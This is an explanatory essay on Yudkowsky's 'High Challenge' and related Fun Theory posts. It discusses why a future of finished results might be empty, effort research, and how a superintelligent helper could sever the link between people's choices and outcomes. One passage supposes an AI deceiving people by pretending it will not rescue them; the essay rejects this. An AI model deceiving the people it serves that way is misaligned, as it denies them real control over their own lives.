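# Yudkowsky's "High Challenge": the argument for keeping challenges in a good future

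## What is "High Challenge", and what question was it written to answer?

"High Challenge" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, about what would be left for people to do if machines could do everything. Yudkowsky argues that a future in which machines do everything for people would not be worth wanting for long. He thinks technology should remove drudgery to make room for better work rather than for idleness.

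Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and had since spent much of his time on how to make very powerful AI safe. He wrote the essay for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with him and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. In March 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, and used his old posts as its first content, which is why people now read the essay there. LessWrong dates the essay to 0:51 Universal Time on 19 December 2008, when it was still 18 December in the United States.

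In the first half of December, Yudkowsky mostly posted about how fast an AI might improve itself. In the middle of the month he turned to what would happen after such a machine arrived if it was a Friendly AI, his term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for people. "High Challenge" is an early piece of his answer, although it doesn't use the words "Friendly AI". It mentions machines that do all the work and, in one example, an "alien superintelligence" with a cancer cure to sell. The companion essays introduce the Friendly AI.

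### The boredom objection

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a very good future worth living in over the long run. It was a response to a serious objection, though its name and stock questions (how much fun is there in the universe, and will we ever run out?) sound like jokes. Critics of research on longer lifespans said that endless life in a perfect world would be boring. Yudkowsky had in mind people like Leon Kass, of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, who, according to Yudkowsky, thought it would be terrible if people lived much past seventy. The novelist Susan Ertz put the point in a popular form when she said that many people who want to live forever don't know what to do on a rainy Sunday.

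Yudkowsky acknowledged that philosophers had already found faults in Kass's arguments, but finding faults in an argument does not help anyone picture that Sunday. He wanted a counterexample, a description of a long and very comfortable life that a reader would choose.

LessWrong's *Fun Theory* entry (2023) gives two complaints. The first is that if people raise their own intelligence to extreme levels, every challenge we know today may bore them. The second is that if superhumanly intelligent machines look after everything, no challenge remains. "High Challenge" is about the second complaint, which an endless supply of interesting problems would not settle, since the machines could solve those too.

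The critics could point to literature for support. George Orwell, in "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun" (1943), remarked that the Christian Heaven, "as usually portrayed, would attract nobody", and he thought secular writers had done little better. He described the future H. G. Wells imagined as a hygienic garden suburb, and believed that the wish not to wake up in such a place had become a political motive. Yudkowsky agreed with Orwell about the books but did not conclude that a good future is impossible to describe. He used the word "eutopia" for a future that is actually good to live in, as opposed to a utopia that only sounds good.

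In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that even a successful future would shock people of the present if they arrived in it without time to adapt. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the whole subject for novelists and futurists, compares them to Benjamin Franklin brought into our time. Franklin would be delighted by some things and horrified by others, including some improvements. One commenter asked how we know that these are improvements, and that Franklin's moral judgment was not simply better than ours. The question is fair, because shock alone is not evidence of progress. Yudkowsky's point holds only in a more modest form, that we can't infer that a future is good from the fact that it is comfortable to imagine.

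Yudkowsky wanted a theory of all this partly for morale, because people will not work to bring about a future if every picture of it looks like a terrible place to live. He also wanted a reply to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. A believer may say that hardship makes people responsible and self-reliant. That defence looks much weaker if one can describe a world that is better even for self-reliance, and in which nobody loses both legs because of a stranger's bad driving.

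His remaining reason connects Fun Theory to AI. People tend to assume that any advanced mind would get bored with repetition and enjoy doing a task well. Yudkowsky thinks these are human traits, and that an AI with a randomly chosen goal would have neither. It might fill a galaxy with paperclips and never get bored. So if challenge belongs in a good future, the designers of a Friendly AI have to know this and build the AI accordingly.

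None of these uses is a reason to believe any particular claim about the good life. A hopeful picture can keep people working without being accurate. Yudkowsky proposes testing such claims by asking whether, on reflection, you would want this life for yourself and for others. That test can persuade readers who share his reaction, but it has much less to offer those who think it over and still prefer a life of ease.

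### Good news and ordinary days

In "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", posted about a day before "High Challenge", Yudkowsky explains why utopias fail. He argues that when people hear of a perfect world, they imagine the moment of being told about it, and "You never have to work again" is wonderful to hear. But life in that world would consist of ordinary days, so they should imagine a typical day ten years later.

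The first law in *31 Laws of Fun* is a version of the same advice. In it, a tired and poverty-stricken peasant hears that heaven has streets of gold and no work, but two months after arriving, it "might not be so much fun". The peasant has good reason to be pleased at the news, because rest after exhausting labour is a real good, and for a peasant probably a very large one. But much of that pleasure comes from the contrast with a life that is about to end, so it is a mistake to use it to judge how good the days in heaven will be.

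A related mistake is to fill the perfect world with things people believe they ought to enjoy. Yudkowsky's example is singing hymns in heaven. Believers are expected to like worship, so nobody can point out that an eternity of it might be boring. A commenter who had spent two years at a bible college objected that the Bible doesn't describe heaven this way. The closing chapters of Revelation, which contain the main description of heaven, do not mention hymns, and most theologians read the golden city there as a symbol. The objection seems right about scripture, but it doesn't weaken the argument, which is about the heaven people commonly imagine. Orwell, too, wrote of heaven "as usually portrayed".

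The diagnosis removes a reason for trusting the appeal of a life without work, but it does not show that such a life would be bad. Someone might picture an ordinary day ten years into idleness and still like it. The diagnosis also applies to a life of challenge. "You will have fascinating and difficult work for ever" is good news when you first hear it too, and that life also has to appeal on an ordinary day years later. So Yudkowsky needs an independent reason for thinking that challenge does better than ease over the long run, and he tries to give one in "High Challenge".

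### The first attempt, in 2002

By then he had been thinking about the question for almost seven years. *Singularity Fun Theory*, a page on his website dated 25 January 2002, opens with a list of worries about transhumans, people whose abilities technology has raised far beyond the present human range. Will eternal life be boring? Does a transhuman need artificial danger to have fun? Would people have to alter their minds until they enjoyed carving table legs for a thousand years, as in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*?

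Yudkowsky starts with an activity he considers fun in the ordinary sense, which is solving a new kind of complex problem that breaks down into subproblems, which break down further. For someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube, working out how to solve it is fun and involves some deep problems. Solving another scrambled cube by the same method is relaxing at best. To get more out of the Cube, that person has to invent a new game, such as looking at a cube after only a few turns and working out how to reverse exactly those turns. A much more intelligent mind would run out of new problems in the Cube sooner, and would see even a four-dimensional version as the same old problem, while a human would find it entirely new.

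Yudkowsky argues that greater intelligence opens up more fun than it uses up. Humans tire of problems that could keep apes busy for years, but they have their own classes of problems, which are far more interesting. He adds that the number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length allowed for stating them, since n binary digits can form 2ⁿ different statements. This is true, but the count includes statements that no one could understand or would care about. His argument requires the number of problems a mind can *comprehend* to grow in the same way with its intelligence, and he admits that he does not have the mathematics to show this. His only support for that claim is a comparison between apes and humans.

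Somebody also has to care about the problems. Yudkowsky uses eating as his model. Evolution attached pleasure to tasting, smelling and chewing throughout the meal, rather than giving people one burst in proportion to the calories they had swallowed. A drive to solve problems should likewise reward solving the subproblems along the way, not only reaching the final answer. He calls this emotional involvement, and proposes that a mind which stays emotionally involved in an ever-growing range of really new problems has a source of fun that never runs out. He dismisses stimulating the pleasure centre directly as the least enlightened course of all.

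On this account nobody needs artificial danger. The involvement comes from the problem, and Yudkowsky is content to let the emotions that belong to personal risk disappear together with the risks. Life does not lose meaning, he says, if one is never afraid of snakes. (He is less at ease about what becomes of altruism when no one needs rescuing.)

The proposal is weaker in places than it looks. Yudkowsky first says he is offering a sufficient condition for fun and that other kinds may exist, but he later calls emotional involvement in new problems "necessary and sufficient" for an inexhaustible supply of fun. He argues only for the weaker claim, and he falls back on it at the end, where he says he wanted to show that at least one solution exists. He also concedes that a built-in passion for Rubik's Cubes is arbitrary from a high enough vantage point. This concession is larger than it may seem,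 because a designer could presumably make a mind that never stops being absorbed, but whether that mind has any reason to be absorbed when a machine would finish the puzzle instantly is a separate question, much closer to the subject of "High Challenge".

In the 2002 page, Yudkowsky left room for an objective morality that might make the whole subject of fun irrelevant. By the time of "Prolegomena" in 2008, he held that human values have no supernatural source and that no outside authority forbids a fun future. A notice at the top of the old page now directs readers to the Fun Theory Sequence, the series of posts that replaced it.

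### The essay among its neighbours

Yudkowsky wrote the sequence between December 2008 and January 2009 and placed "High Challenge" second, after "Prolegomena". "Complex Novelty", from 20 December, addresses the complaint about supply, that minds that learn quickly might not have enough new problems. "Living By Your Own Strength", from 22 December, is about people doing things themselves, with their own brains and bodies or with tools they understand. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky considers how a much stronger agent could help weaker ones and still let their choices make a difference.

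"High Challenge" also appears in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), a book that collects 333 of Yudkowsky's essays in twenty-six sequences. *Value Theory Sequence*, in the fifth of the book's six parts, lists it as the fourteenth of seventeen essays. The only other Fun Theory posts listed are "Sympathetic Minds", just before it, and "Serious Stories", just after. Most of the other essays are about what morality is and whether every possible mind would have to accept it. Among them, "High Challenge" reads less as advice about the future than as an example of a human value that an AI would lack unless somebody instilled it. The list omits the essay's three neighbours from the original sequence, so a reader who meets it there does not get Yudkowsky's account of how a powerful helper ought to behave.

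The sequence ends with *31 Laws of Fun* (26 January 2009), which condenses "High Challenge" into its third law: "Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it." Yudkowsky says the same is true of a life, so the aim should be to replace dull and menial tasks with better challenges rather than to abolish work. He deliberately left the background theory out of the list, so the law gives his recommendation without the reasoning behind it.

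## Why would a world of finished results be empty?

Yudkowsky starts "High Challenge" from a familiar prophecy that machines will do all the work, even intellectual work such as engineering, while people own the capital and never have to work again. When asked whether people will be bored, those who make this prophecy answer that people can play much better computer games than ours.

But even easy games take effort, with stretches that are hard for ten minutes or so. Yudkowsky therefore imagines future programs that take over when a player gets stuck or bored. One programmer is then making the game harder while another makes it easier, which looks wasteful, so it would be simpler to make the game easy in the first place. On this reasoning, players want gold and experience points, so an easier game is more fun because it yields more gold per hour. Applying the same reasoning to each easier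 game ends with a person staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN", and Yudkowsky adds that somebody may build a robot to do that too.

This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes an assumption by deriving something absurd from it. The assumption here is that people value play for its winnings and that effort is only the price. Write W for the winnings, e for the effort and c for the cost of each unit of effort. The value of a game is then

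V = W − c·e

and for any given W, V is greatest when e = 0. A game with no effort in it is the "YOU WIN" screen. Hardly anyone wants that screen, so the formula must be wrong about play.

It could be wrong in more than one way. Effort might be enjoyable in itself, up to a point, or the winnings might be worth something only to a player who has earned them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen allows for both in *Defending Games*, where the value of playing may lie in achievement, aesthetic experience, education or fitness, as long as that value has a special relationship to the struggle against obstacles. Yudkowsky doesn't need to choose between these, but his reductio doesn't work against a defender of ease who gives up on games and says that people will spend their days on music, food and films, which nobody enjoys for the sake of winning.

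Yudkowsky concludes that low-quality work should give way to high-quality work, which goes further than his reductio supports. The reductio shows that winnings are not everything, but not that people need work. He also never defines quality.

*David Udell's Shortform* describes a broader version of the problem, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, in which machines also do people's leisure for them. Nobody would study for fun, because they could ask "the local benevolent god" to put the knowledge painlessly into their heads, and studying in order to learn would be masochism. I think this case is harder for Yudkowsky than the game is, because knowledge is useful however a person gets it. Someone who accepted an offer to wake up speaking French would lose nothing, unless learning French has some value beyond being able to speak it.

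### Are games synthetic work?

Yudkowsky suggests that a computer game is just synthetic work, meaning effort that a designer has made necessary. If people abolish real work and then have to invent a substitute, they seem to have taken an unnecessary step.

One reader responded to the essay by defining work as whatever you would rather have someone else do for you, such as cleaning the toilet, which people do only because they want a clean toilet. By this definition, a game that someone wants to play is not work, and the reader concluded that we should get rid of work. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. Yudkowsky uses "work" for effort towards a goal, while the reader uses it for effort that nobody wants to make, which is roughly what Yudkowsky calls low-quality work.

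Cleaning the toilet is still useful whether or not anyone enjoys it, while killing the dragon is useful only within the game. Another reader, a father who said he loved fighting, had given up its physical risk and found online combat a poor but welcome substitute. For him, the lack of serious consequences was a reason to play. So moving from work to games loses the usefulness but also removes some dangers.

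A third reader had used scripts to let bots do the boring parts of an online game, much as in Yudkowsky's story. The reader noticed that an extraordinarily efficient way of doing something is an invention outside a game but cheating inside one, where the developers will try to stop it. This seems to me the best evidence that games are a poor substitute for some kinds of work, because a player mostly has to solve the problem as set, while an engineer can change it.

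Some games may also be closer to work than their players suppose. In *A sense that one has completed, with digital certainty, a task*, Belshaw points to an article by the late David Golumbia that questioned what people are doing when they play role-playing games and shooters. The title describes the satisfaction of such games well. A reader who had spent over a thousand hours in three years on the online role-playing game *World of Warcraft* similarly said that its goals are clear, progress goes only upwards, and rewards arrive in a steady trickle. The rewards evidently matter to this player as signs of progress, and a player who received them all on the first day would have no progress to enjoy.

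*Fun Theory in EverQuest*, an excerpt from a former player's newsletter, applies Yudkowsky's law about video games to a real case. *EverQuest* was an online role-playing game that preceded *World of Warcraft*, and its players explored dungeons in groups of up to six. The player complains that *World of Warcraft* eliminated the work and lost something valuable with it. Much of that work was fiddly, such as travelling long distances and "camping", which meant waiting for a chance at a particular item. But these chores gave players reasons to deal with one another, so removing a chore also removed a kind of social contact. A prized pair of boots also showed that the owner had made an effort, which it would not have done if everyone had been given the boots for free.

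The player had once reasoned like Yudkowsky's prophet. They chose to be a Necromancer, a character who can fight alone, to gain levels quickly. They later felt they had misunderstood the game, regretted the choice, and wished they had picked a character who was practically useless outside a group.

This is one nostalgic person's testimony, and they admit they might have felt the same about *World of Warcraft* if they had been born five years later. The newer game also still required effort. One of Yudkowsky's readers described raids by up to forty players, which took so much preparation that a friend kept a calendar for them. A defender of *World of Warcraft* could say that its designers followed Yudkowsky's advice by cutting the drudgery and keeping the difficult parts. The dispute is then over whether crossing a continent on foot is drudgery. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove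 low-quality work, because a dull task can support something people value, and they may not notice until it is gone.

### Goals you can finish

Yudkowsky argues more generally that many goals can't give a life long-run meaning, because people can achieve them and then be done. He recommends goals that are good to pursue, not just good to satisfy. One reader, for example, loved to crochet but had little interest in owning crocheted things, and so left many projects unfinished.

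He restates the distinction in terms of dimensions. A 3D goal concerns how the world is at a moment, such as "there is no cancer", and a 4D value concerns how things unfold over time. A 3D goal can be written as a score U(final state), and a 4D value as a score U(whole history). Two histories that end in the same state must get the same score under U(final state), but they can get different scores under U(whole history).

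Suppose two women remember climbing the same mountain alone. Anna did climb it, but Beth slept at the bottom while a machine gave her the memory, the tired muscles, the blisters and the photographs. The machine also left everything else just as it would have been if Beth had made the climb. Someone who values only the final state has no basis for preferring Anna's climb to Beth's sleep, but someone who values the whole history can prefer it because only Anna went up the mountain.

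The example answers a reader who saw no meaningful difference between the two kinds of value. The reader argued that the final state already contains the past, because brains store memories physically. But the final state contains only a record of the past, and a record can be false. A past event can also leave no record. If Anna forgets her climb and every trace of it disappears, the climb will still be part of the history. The reader could insist that a false memory is as good as a true one, but that would be a claim about what is valuable, not a proof that the two formulas are equivalent.

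The reader could make a slightly better reply using physics. If the laws of nature are reversible, the complete final state of the universe determines everything that came before it, so Anna's case and Beth's could not end in exactly the same universe. A way of valuing that final state could therefore depend on the past. But it would have to reconstruct the climb from scattered light and heat, and it would still be a way of valuing histories, expressed in a more complicated form. The reader's argument was about memories, which do not determine the past on their own.

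Yudkowsky thinks the result sometimes matters more than the process. In his example, you have worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, gaining knowledge, skill and friends, when an alien superintelligence offers you one for thirty dollars. He says you should "shut up and take it", since the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun of solving the problem. Curing cancer is a fine goal for people now, but not a plausible one for a galactic civilisation.

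Yudkowsky treats curing cancer as a 3D goal that overrides the pleasure of the search. But if only the final state counted, a cure today and a cure in twenty years would be equally good, provided that both ended with no cancer. Buying the cure at once is better because people would otherwise suffer and die in the meantime, and their suffering is part of the history. A 4D value can therefore explain the exception on its own, because it counts both the researcher's satisfaction and the patients' pain, and the pain is far larger.

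### Why not passive bliss?

The same flexibility creates a gap in the argument. A thousand years of effortless pleasure is also a history. A value that adds up the pleasure of every moment is a 4D value and is never finished, yet a person lying still could satisfy it perfectly. Moving from 3D goals to 4D values rules out the idea that one final success could be enough, but it does not make challenge necessary.

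Yudkowsky asks why the valuable process should not be one of passive experience, which he calls the "Buddhist Heaven". The label is loose, since Buddhists do not generally describe nirvana as a heaven. He first doubts that he would know how to set up a mind that only experiences passively. Even when you lie in bed not trying to think, your thoughts come from brain areas that evolved to solve problems. He asks how much of a brain you could remove and still have someone there to feel the pleasure, but he declines to answer, so this remains a doubt about feasibility.

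Yudkowsky's answer is that he would not want a world of finished results. Natural selection built him to do things, but he doesn't offer that as a justification, because human nature includes plenty that people would rather lose. He appeals instead to what he, as a human, wishes to become, which is not "a happy blob". This is a good reason for Yudkowsky to stay active, but it gives no reason to someone with a different wish.

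One such person, a LessWrong commenter, complained that Yudkowsky writes as if nobody could care about inner experience for its own sake, and as if people must value video games or science rather than the pleasure they get from them. If a well-behaved superhuman AI arrived, the commenter said, they would ask it to alter their brain so that they no longer felt bored, and they felt lucky to have that preference. A couple of years later, the same person wrote that such futures deeply distressed them, and that they needed to be useful and have some effect on the world to enjoy life. Another commenter quoted the earlier remarks and asked whether they still agreed with them. Yudkowsky's test is what people want on reflection, and this person seems to have given two different answers.

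Altering people's brains and then asking whether they approve won't settle whether the change was good. One reader predicted that people who tried pure bliss would never want it to stop, and another replied that people with jelly in place of a brain wouldn't object either. The reply is a good one, but it also applies to a mind redesigned to love difficulty, which would approve of the result too.

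Yudkowsky's better reply is that people can value things outside their own minds. It may matter to him whether the person he loves is a human being or a convincing chatbot that feels nothing, even if he never finds out. The standard test for this is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. If experience were all you cared about, you would have no reason to refuse to plug in for life. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things, not only to experience doing them.

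People may refuse to plug into the machine for other reasons, such as attachment to the life they already have. Philosophers have since reversed the case by asking what you would do if you learned that you had been in the machine all along and someone offered to disconnect you. A reader who would never have plugged in may well hesitate to leave. Even a firm refusal to plug in supports only a wish for contact with reality, because someone can turn down the machine and still want an easy life outside it.

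Nozick's less famous "result machine" comes closer to Yudkowsky's subject. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced yourself, so it involves no illusion. Such machines disturbed Nozick because they would live our lives for us. Anyone who shares that reaction has a reason to object to a world of finished results, beyond any based on the experience machine alone. The commenter who wanted a brain that could not be bored would probably not share Nozick's reaction.

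### Do people want effort?

Much psychological evidence suggests that people dislike mental effort, which is not what psychologists might expect if people valued the doing as much as Yudkowsky thinks. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, a 2024 meta-analysis by David, Vassena and Bijleveld, combined studies that used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. It covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, according to Simply Psychology's digest, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect*. Tasks rated higher for mental effort were also rated higher for frustration, with a coefficient of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

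David and colleagues took this as evidence that mental effort is inherently aversive. In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid call that conclusion premature. One reason for caution is that frustration is only part of how a task feels. Someone can be frustrated by a proof for a week and still be delighted with the week, and a question about frustration won't measure the delight. David and colleagues accept that people sometimes seek out effort, and they propose an account meant to reconcile this with effort being unpleasant.

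It also matters whether people choose the effort they make. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* separates the effort a task requires from the effort a person chooses to give. Required effort tended to go with negative feelings and chosen effort with positive ones, perhaps because people resent a lack of control. Yudkowsky left low-quality work undefined, and this finding suggests that work might be low-quality partly because nobody chose it.

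People can also dread effort before it starts. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes an experiment in which participants would accept some pain to avoid a mental task. Yudkowsky could say that this is the "good news" mistake again, since the participants were judging the task in advance and not while doing it. The ratings in the meta-analysis are harder to dismiss this way, because people were rating tasks they had done.

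Experiments with AI come closer to what he predicted. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. One group let the AI do everything, from ideas to editing, and only accepted or rejected its output. A second group planned the story before the AI drafted it, and a third worked with the AI throughout. The first group was the least satisfied, although all three took about the same time. That fits Yudkowsky's view, but the first group also wrote worse stories than the third and had been told not to contribute ideas. Their dissatisfaction may have come from the quality of the story or from that restriction as much as from having so little to do. Repeating the experiment with a current model, which writes far better, would help to separate these explanations.

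In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people lose AI help. In three randomised experiments, some participants worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Pay did not depend on correct answers and anyone could press "skip", so skipping was a fair sign that someone did not want to try.

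| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this with a test beforehand, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In that experiment, 61% of AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and they later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well in the first test, but they had chosen how to use the AI, so their choices may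 reflect an existing difference in motivation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder and asking for help again becomes more attractive. They did not test this explanation, and they measured skipping only minutes after the help ended. If it is right, people who have grown used to finished results might come to prefer them. They could then end up at Yudkowsky's "YOU WIN" screen more easily, but there would also be less reason to share his confidence that they would find it empty. Still, in both experiments, people without AI attempted about nine in ten of the final fraction problems for no extra money, even though fractions are far from what he meant by high-quality work.

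## What makes a challenge real when an AI could do the task?

At the end of *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky imagines a race along a track and asks for true effort, true victory and true experience. True effort means running with your own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button marked "Win". True victory requires real competitors and a real chance of losing to them. No outside agent can have chosen the winner in advance, but the laws of physics can still determine the result, because your training and nerve are among the physical causes. True experience requires somebody to live through the race, which excludes a program without feelings that merely imitates it trillions of times a second.

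A race can meet some of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a powerful AI has secretly arranged for Maya to win, and she runs until she can hardly stand. Her effort and exhaustion are genuine, but she hasn't really beaten anyone. A reader who rejects Yudkowsky's claim that people can value things outside their own minds will see nothing wrong with her victory.

### Whose strength is it?

Yudkowsky adds that runners never designed their own leg muscles, so they race on strength that isn't theirs. He says a race between robot cars would be "a purer contest of their designers". Readers objected that nobody designed their own brain either. One asked what would happen if people repeatedly redesigned their brains. They might all arrive at the same design, and a contest between identical contestants would be dull. Or those who started with better brains would stay ahead, perhaps by a growing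 margin. The reader added that scoring people on effort would not help, because some are born with more willpower.

Yudkowsky replied that he had said "purer", not "pure". Nobody can make themselves from nothing, but someone who has rewritten their own legs understands the muscles they run on. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the worry about identical contestants. It also makes owning your strength a matter of degree, which leaves it unclear how much ownership a true effort requires. If a true effort required self-designed muscles, no runner in history would have made one. It seems better to call an effort yours when the result depends on what you do with the abilities you have, and to treat designing more of those abilities yourself as a further ambition.

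Yudkowsky took up that ambition three days later in *Living By Your Own Strength*. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while modern people depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepts that our civilisation can't do without specialists, but says that one with power to spare could let people acquire new strengths of their own instead of relying on devices that are ever harder to understand.

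When LessWrong later reran the post, one reader pointed out that our ancestors also divided their labour, between men, women, children and slaves. Another said that a team of specialists will solve a mysterious crime faster than one person working alone. Speed is a weak argument for such a team if a machine could solve the case at once. But the same reader also asked whether you would rather make your own tools or buy perfect ones from someone else and concentrate on your life. That question is about how people want to spend their time, so it remains open even if machines are cheap.

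### Two ways help can go wrong

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes steering your life as squeezing the future towards the outcomes you prefer. A helper squeezes it in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't foresee much, so they leave you plenty to do, but a far more intelligent helper might leave you little.

Yudkowsky sees two dangers in such help. It could be so strong that your choices no longer affect what happens to you, or people could trust it so much that they stop trying. Some rich parents already do this to their children. A child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has things to do, but may not have strong enough reasons to do them, though he grants that not every such child turns out this way.

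An AI might try to keep people alert by pretending that it won't rescue them, then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky says this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do, and a Friendly AI would have to respect that. He is also wary of altering people so that they don't relax when they are safe, and would rather change their surroundings first.

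The broken link is harder to see, and he illustrates it with money. An AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it hands you $250. Another AI simply gives you $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn your $999,750 on top. Write w for what you earn. Your final sum is then

max(w, 1,000,000) with the first AI, and

w + 1,000,000 with the second.

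If you work a little harder and earn one more dollar, the first AI's gift shrinks from $250 to $249, and you still end up with $1,000,000, the same as if you had done nothing all year. With the first AI, another dollar of earnings makes you a dollar richer only after you pass a million, whereas with the second it does so from the start.

The first AI's gift erases every difference between outcomes below a million, while the second AI's gift raises every possible outcome by the same amount and so preserves the differences. This is why Yudkowsky can say that the second AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less", even though you earned 99.975% of the total with the first AI and slightly less than half with the second.

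Yudkowsky considers an objection: the first AI hands over the $250 and leaves, so if you then refuse to work, you will have $250 instead of a million, and your choices matter after all. His answer draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave behind a smaller, certain sum. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, reasoning as though his choice settled the forecast. By the same reasoning, if you were going to refuse to work, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole million.

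Many people reject that reasoning, but the example doesn't depend on it. If the AI waits until the end of the year and then makes up the shortfall, your final sum is max(w, 1,000,000), and the AI doesn't have to forecast anything. Benefits work the same way when they fall by a dollar for every dollar a person earns.

### Does it matter how the AI decided?

The opponent's next objection, a better one, imagines another AI that gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. Its gift and your final sum are the same as with the second AI, but it would have given you more if you had earned less.

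| What the AI aims at | Gift if you earn $999,750 | Final sum | Final sum if you earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A gift of $1,000,000, whatever you earn | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |
| Exactly $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

Someone who welcomes the flat gift but resents the exact target judges two identical gifts differently because of how the AI arrived at them. The opponent asks how a Friendly AI is supposed to help a person with such values.

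Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes care only about what works, as with a cancer cure, and sometimes care about how they get there. If they don't want an outside agent to steer them too closely, the AI has to respect that, even though doing so makes the AI's reasoning matter. He adds that this reasoning shows in what the AI does, since an AI that wasn't aiming at a million would be very unlikely to hand over exactly $250.

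A reader put this more clearly by suggesting that whether a challenge is real depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, not on the inner details of its algorithm. This makes the idea much less strange. An employee who gets a promotion might still feel cheated if the boss had secretly made the decision months ago, because good work would have made no difference. The employee can feel this without any theory about the boss's brain.

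Another reader thought that the top-up leaves the person more control than Yudkowsky admits, because they can still choose between earning their riches, with only a pittance from the AI, and living idly on a fortune from it. The reader argued that somebody who cares so much about how the AI chose its gift ought also to care about how they came by the money. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, given his own 4D values. Under the top-up, you can't change how much money you end up with unless you earn more than a million, but you still control how you get it. That takes little away from someone who works for love of the work, but it defeats the purpose for someone who works to become richer than they would otherwise have been.

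### Rules instead of a guardian

Yudkowsky took his remedy from the law. He was surprised to learn that courts usually follow old decisions to keep the law predictable, since he had assumed they did so out of respect for the past. People can make contracts and plans only if they know how a court will treat them. When the law is stable, people can use it to improve their own lives, so judges don't have to perfect their lives for them.

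Yudkowsky compares this with prayer. People would pray to anything that resembled a god. But nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane. People know gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, so they learn how it works and use it. A powerful AI could therefore give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around, and otherwise leave them alone. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that the rules should be the same for everyone. He offers this arrangement as a minimum that any better idea would have to match.

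One reader drew a comparison with welfare payments, and was about 99% certain of preferring fixed rules to an official who decides how much each person deserves or withholds money to improve the recipients. Another worried that "improved" rules would be too complicated for people to follow, leaving everyone living inside an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. He thinks modern law is already too complicated to meet this standard, and proposed that one person should be able to read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

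Stable rules can still break the link, however. The first AI's policy, "Anyone who earns less than a million dollars receives the difference," breaks it even though the rule is stable, easy to understand and the same for everyone, and no official meddles in anyone's life. Giving everybody a flat million preserves the link, but it also gives the whole population a small trust fund, so it may invite the slackness that Yudkowsky fears. Besides being stable, the rules have to leave differences that people care about.

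It also matters how much the AI foresees when it chooses the rules. If it could predict every life under each possible set of rules and picked one because of who would win and lose, it would still be choosing the outcomes. So the remedy seems to require the AI to limit its forecasting as well as its meddling. Yudkowsky hints at this in his dialogue, where an AI that forecasts in less detail is treated as less intrusive.

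### The shortcut in the corner of your eye

In *Harmful Options*, a post from 25 December 2008, Yudkowsky doubts that an AI that leaves people alone but will do anything they ask respects both their freedom and their efforts. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible side corridor that avoids every enemy and supplies all the items and experience the player would have won the hard way. He thinks even a player who resolutely refuses to use the corridor will enjoy the game less.

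An ideally rational player could ignore the corridor, since an option they know is worse can't hurt them, but real players have limited time and willpower. Yudkowsky bases part of his case on psychological research finding that extra choices make people less satisfied. A reader later pointed to work suggesting that this effect is rare or absent. The corridor example doesn't depend on that research, though, because a single easy way out is enough to spoil the game.

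Players in the comments recognised the problem. One found that the ventilation shafts in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, which lead round almost every obstacle, undermined an otherwise well-designed game. Another played *Skyrim* on a hard setting and was tempted to lower the difficulty after each bad fight, but still found the game more satisfying overall that way, so the temptation evidently doesn't have to ruin a challenge. People also run marathons along bus routes, but a bus ride wouldn't give them what they came for, whereas taking the corridor gets a player nearly everything they were fighting for. An AI that can supply any result will usually be more like the corridor.

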